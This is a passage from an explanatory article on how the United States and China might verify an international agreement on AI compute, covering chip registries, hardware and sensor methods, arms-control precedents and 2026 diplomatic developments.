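| Declarations of sites, chips and training runs | What exactly the rival claims | Whether the claim is true |
| A registry of chips by serial number and location | Whether registered chips have gone missing | Chips that nobody registered |
| Inspections | Whether the chips are where the registry puts them | What the chips do after the inspectors leave |
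| Meters for power and network traffic | How hard the chips work, and whether they exchange data as they would in training | Which model they are working on |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether that work produced the declared model | Work that nobody declared |
| Cryptographic or on-chip proof | Whether a chip ran a particular program, without showing the program to inspectors | Chips with forged or missing security features |

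A registry takes little work to check. If it lists 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who look for 300 serial numbers at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this check would not detect smuggled chips that were never registered, and China may have the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s in such chips.

The simplest cryptographic tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. A developer could give inspectors the hash of its training records on the day of a run and keep the records. If it altered the records later, they would no longer match the hash. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Proving a whole training run this way would probably take far more computation than the run itself.

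*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models? Do those models have the properties the rule requires? Has the owner accounted for everything its known data centres did? Does the owner have hidden data centres?

Accounting for the computing done at known data centres requires great precision. The 100 MW site in the earlier calculation could supply 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If its owner could account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would still be 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-V3. A power meter alone can't measure computing that precisely, because developers' efficiency varies by much more than 1%.

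Re-running is more precise but covers only what the developer declares. Suppose the developer divides its record of a run into 10,000 pieces, of which 100 are false. Inspectors who re-run 200 pieces at random use 2% of the original run's computation and have an 87% chance of including a false piece. If only 10 pieces are false, the chance falls to 18%.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Their early working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

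One layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip could block unapproved software at start-up and keep a log of what it ran, which inspectors would analyse without seeing the model. This layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its log, because they could then forge the log. The manufacturer might also have built in a back door, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's designs and Washington would have to trust Huawei's. Basic versions of these features are already common, but nobody has shown that they can withstand attack by a determined state, and owners might have to replace less secure chips.

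Network taps are separate devices that record the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner declared. Some could fit existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Researchers have not yet shown that the recorded traffic can prove a cluster ran only what its owner claimed. Each side would also worry that the other had turned the tap into a spying device.

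Analog sensors measure things like power use, and inspectors use the readings to estimate the chips' total work. They then re-run samples of the declared work to check whether it adds up to that total. An owner could cheat by writing code and data designed to pass the sample checks, or by claiming its software was inefficient while using the spare capacity for something else. This layer needs tamper-proof enclosures and a small computing cluster that both sides trust with their secrets, neither of which is ready.

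The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations privately, interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them, and intelligence agencies collect what they can without permission. All three have precedents and need little new technology. But a small, loyal team may have no whistleblower, and its members may lie well in interviews. An agency that catches a violation may be unable to convince other countries of it without exposing its source.

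Scher and Thiergart reached broadly similar conclusions a year earlier.

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Cheats could probably get round them until research advances | Minimal versions soon, but current chips may not withstand a state |
| Taps and other secure add-on devices | Some could fit existing chips; unsolved problems remain | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years |
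| Sensors and re-running | Unsolved problems; needs trusted clusters | Difficult for the same reason |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available early, effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Not one of the six layers | Possible immediately, if the host lets them in |

The clearest disagreement is about staff, and it may come down to how many people a violation requires. On technology, Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of their methods need years of research. They are still fairly hopeful because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. That makes the problem political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

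They also suggest limiting what chips can do instead of monitoring their use. Inspectors could group 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but could not easily be combined with other groups for a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. But researchers keep reducing the traffic that distributed training needs, so inspectors might have to tighten the limit until it also interfered with ordinary use.

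Having six layers helps less if several can fail together. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, there would be a 98% chance that at least one caught it. But a loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would be hard for a foreign service to recruit from. Taps and sensors both depend on secure equipment that each side has vetted. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, the chance would fall to 88%.

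### Enough transparency, but not too much

Governments may reject a verification method even if it works. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an agreement must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable to attack. Vaynman develops the idea in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

Suppose an agreement on AI would be worth 20 units to each country, in spending and danger avoided. Each country also expects some loss from a rival's undetected cheating and some from what inspectors learn about the country itself.

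| Access | Loss from undetected cheating | Loss from exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Chip counts and power meters | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Models, code and records | 3 | 25 | 28 |

Only the middle arrangement has a total loss below the 20 it saves. If better concealment raised its cheating loss from 15 to 18, no arrangement would be worth signing. But if a device let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing the models, the exposure in the last row would fall from 25 to 10, and full access would become the best option, with a total loss of 13.

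A rival could use a list of AI data centres to choose targets, which matters more if states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Inspectors might also notice how a site gets its power and cooling, or copy a model's weights. The fear of spying is reasonable, since American and Soviet arms control teams routinely had an intelligence component, according to Vaynman, and both sides quietly accepted it.

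She argues that better sensors can therefore make agreements either easier or harder to reach. A better satellite helps because a state can use it with or without an agreement, so signing one exposes the other side to nothing new. A better sensor inside the rival's building may make an agreement harder to reach, because it also collects more information unrelated to compliance. A meter that reports a data centre's total power once an hour reveals little, but one that takes thousands of readings a second might reveal details of how the developer trains its models.

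Vaynman thinks controls that both sides can confirm would help, such as a camera that can record only at an agreed resolution. The inspected state would want to examine the device to confirm that limit, but it could also learn from this how to fool the device. The two sides would therefore have to design one that was still reliable when both knew exactly how it worked.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this argument to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost all technology has both, they note, so this alone can't explain why some weapons are harder to limit than others. They point to two differences:

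- How easily can an outsider distinguish the military version from the civilian one? If the two look alike, inspectors need much closer access to detect cheating.
- How widely do the armed forces and the economy use the technology? If it is everywhere, the same close access reveals many unrelated secrets.

An agreement is least likely when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Military AI seems to be a clear example, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and the difference may be a few lines of instructions. Large clusters of AI chips are a better target for an agreement because they are easy to distinguish from ordinary computers, although it is hard to tell what their owners use them for. Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory against many modern weapons technologies and found that how widely a technology was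 used and how easily its uses could be distinguished correlated strongly with whether agreements succeeded. This supports the theory but does not show that either feature caused the outcomes.

### The test-ban precedent

The talks on banning nuclear tests show how this trade-off can shape a treaty. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and recommended about 170 monitoring posts around the world. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been explosions, but the Soviet Union suspected the inspectors would spy. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, and Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three.

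Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. Three random visits would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the five, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But even the American figure of seven visits relied heavily on good seismology, or on a small risk of being caught deterring a cheat.

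In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The treaty has no inspections, because each country could monitor the banned tests with its own instruments. A similar AI treaty would restrict things that satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centres, but not what the chips inside them are doing.

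But a serious drawback of this pattern is that countries can shift to whatever a treaty still allows. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did not stop either country from developing new warheads. A limit on large data centres could similarly push training into many small ones, especially if distributed training keeps improving.

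AI is also harder to monitor than underground nuclear testing. An explosion sends seismic waves across continents, whereas a training run may leave no distinctive trace outside the building. Countries had little commercial reason to set off nuclear explosions, but companies run AI chips all day to make money.

The later history is more encouraging. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped them agree on how to verify the limit. The equivalent for AI would be a trial at one data centre in each country, before any treaty depends on it. It might be worth starting early, since the joint measurements came 25 years after the 1963 treaty.

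### What Washington and Beijing have said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would start talks on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed this the following week, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage.

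A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, top American officials still doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all. The officials' doubts are well founded for any agreement that depends on knowing what chips are being used for, because the technology to check this isn't ready. They are much less justified for a limit on very large buildings or an exchange of warnings.

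Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed such an exchange on 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Treasury Secretary spoke of moving from "opaque to more transparency", while the Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that the two had discussed AI. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

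By the end of the summit the two governments had agreed to an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and sets the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text keeps the term "AI" and says "in November". Neither passage mentions declarations, inspections or any other way to check what each side reports.

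Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session that month. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

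Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and said during the trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But on 20 November, back at the White House, he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would begin. He may see a deal between two leaders as different from global regulation, or he may not have settled on a policy.

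The Chinese record is more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is an appeal for cooperation rather than a joint commitment. The White House had not published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

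Bessent was more specific on American television, where he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that in late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

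A rule on human involvement would be very hard to verify. An officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves every recommendation in two seconds could leave the same entry in a log. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to command systems, which no military would willingly show a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits. Xi and Joe Biden reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, but AFP notes that little further cooperation followed. Such promises may still have some value, because each military can build them into its own orders and training.

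### Modest first steps and their opponents

The incident channel is the easiest place to start, and even without inspectors it could give each government some evidence of how fully the other reports. Suppose American intelligence independently learns of ten serious Chinese incidents in a year, and Beijing has reported eight of them. That suggests Beijing reports about 80% of its serious incidents, though the true share could be lower, because the incidents foreigners can discover may also be the hardest to hide. A poor record would be a reason not to rely on Beijing's declarations in a larger agreement. China could check American reports in the same way.

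Sharing test methods could also give both governments results they can check. They could run the same tests on an open-weight model and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal anything about its own secret models, and a mismatch in scores would show where their methods differed.

After that, each country could open one ordinary data centre to the other for a trial in which inspectors would count chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts to defeat the equipment, which would show whether the methods work before a treaty depends on them. A successful trial would not rule out violations elsewhere, because each country would choose a site with little to hide.

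Domestic oversight could make it easier for rivals to agree to verification. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with continuing access to training. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of public AI services, but the rules give outside evaluators no such role, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. If the United States and China both had such evaluators, each might find it less alarming to let them answer a few agreed questions from the other side.

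Some campaigners want to move much faster. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned with extinction risk from AI, wants mutual monitoring to ensure that neither country builds systems that improve themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which shares that concern, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

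At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold. The 100 MW site would pass the ban threshold in about ten hours, which is why the draft puts inspectors in large data centres. Scher and colleagues set out stages towards the full agreement, but acknowledge that under it the United States would give up its lead and secrets could leak, and that it does not yet have enough political support.

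Trump's opposition to regulation is the most immediate obstacle to any binding agreement. Many people who worry about AI also give priority to keeping America's lead. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in September that "You cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times. That position is compatible with inspections, but not with an agreement that lets China catch up.

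China's position is less clear. Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing seemed increasingly willing to discuss an agreement, partly because it appeared to be falling behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought it "a huge leap" to assume that China wanted a negotiated solution while it was at a disadvantage. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing has welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. That conflicts with Trump's rejection of global rules.

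Export controls on chips would also give Beijing a reason to leave smuggled chips out of its registry, even if it had no secret AI project, because the serial numbers could help American investigators find the companies that supplied the chips. Washington could offer not to use the registry to enforce the controls, but China would have to believe the promise, and supporters of the controls would probably object that it rewarded smuggling.
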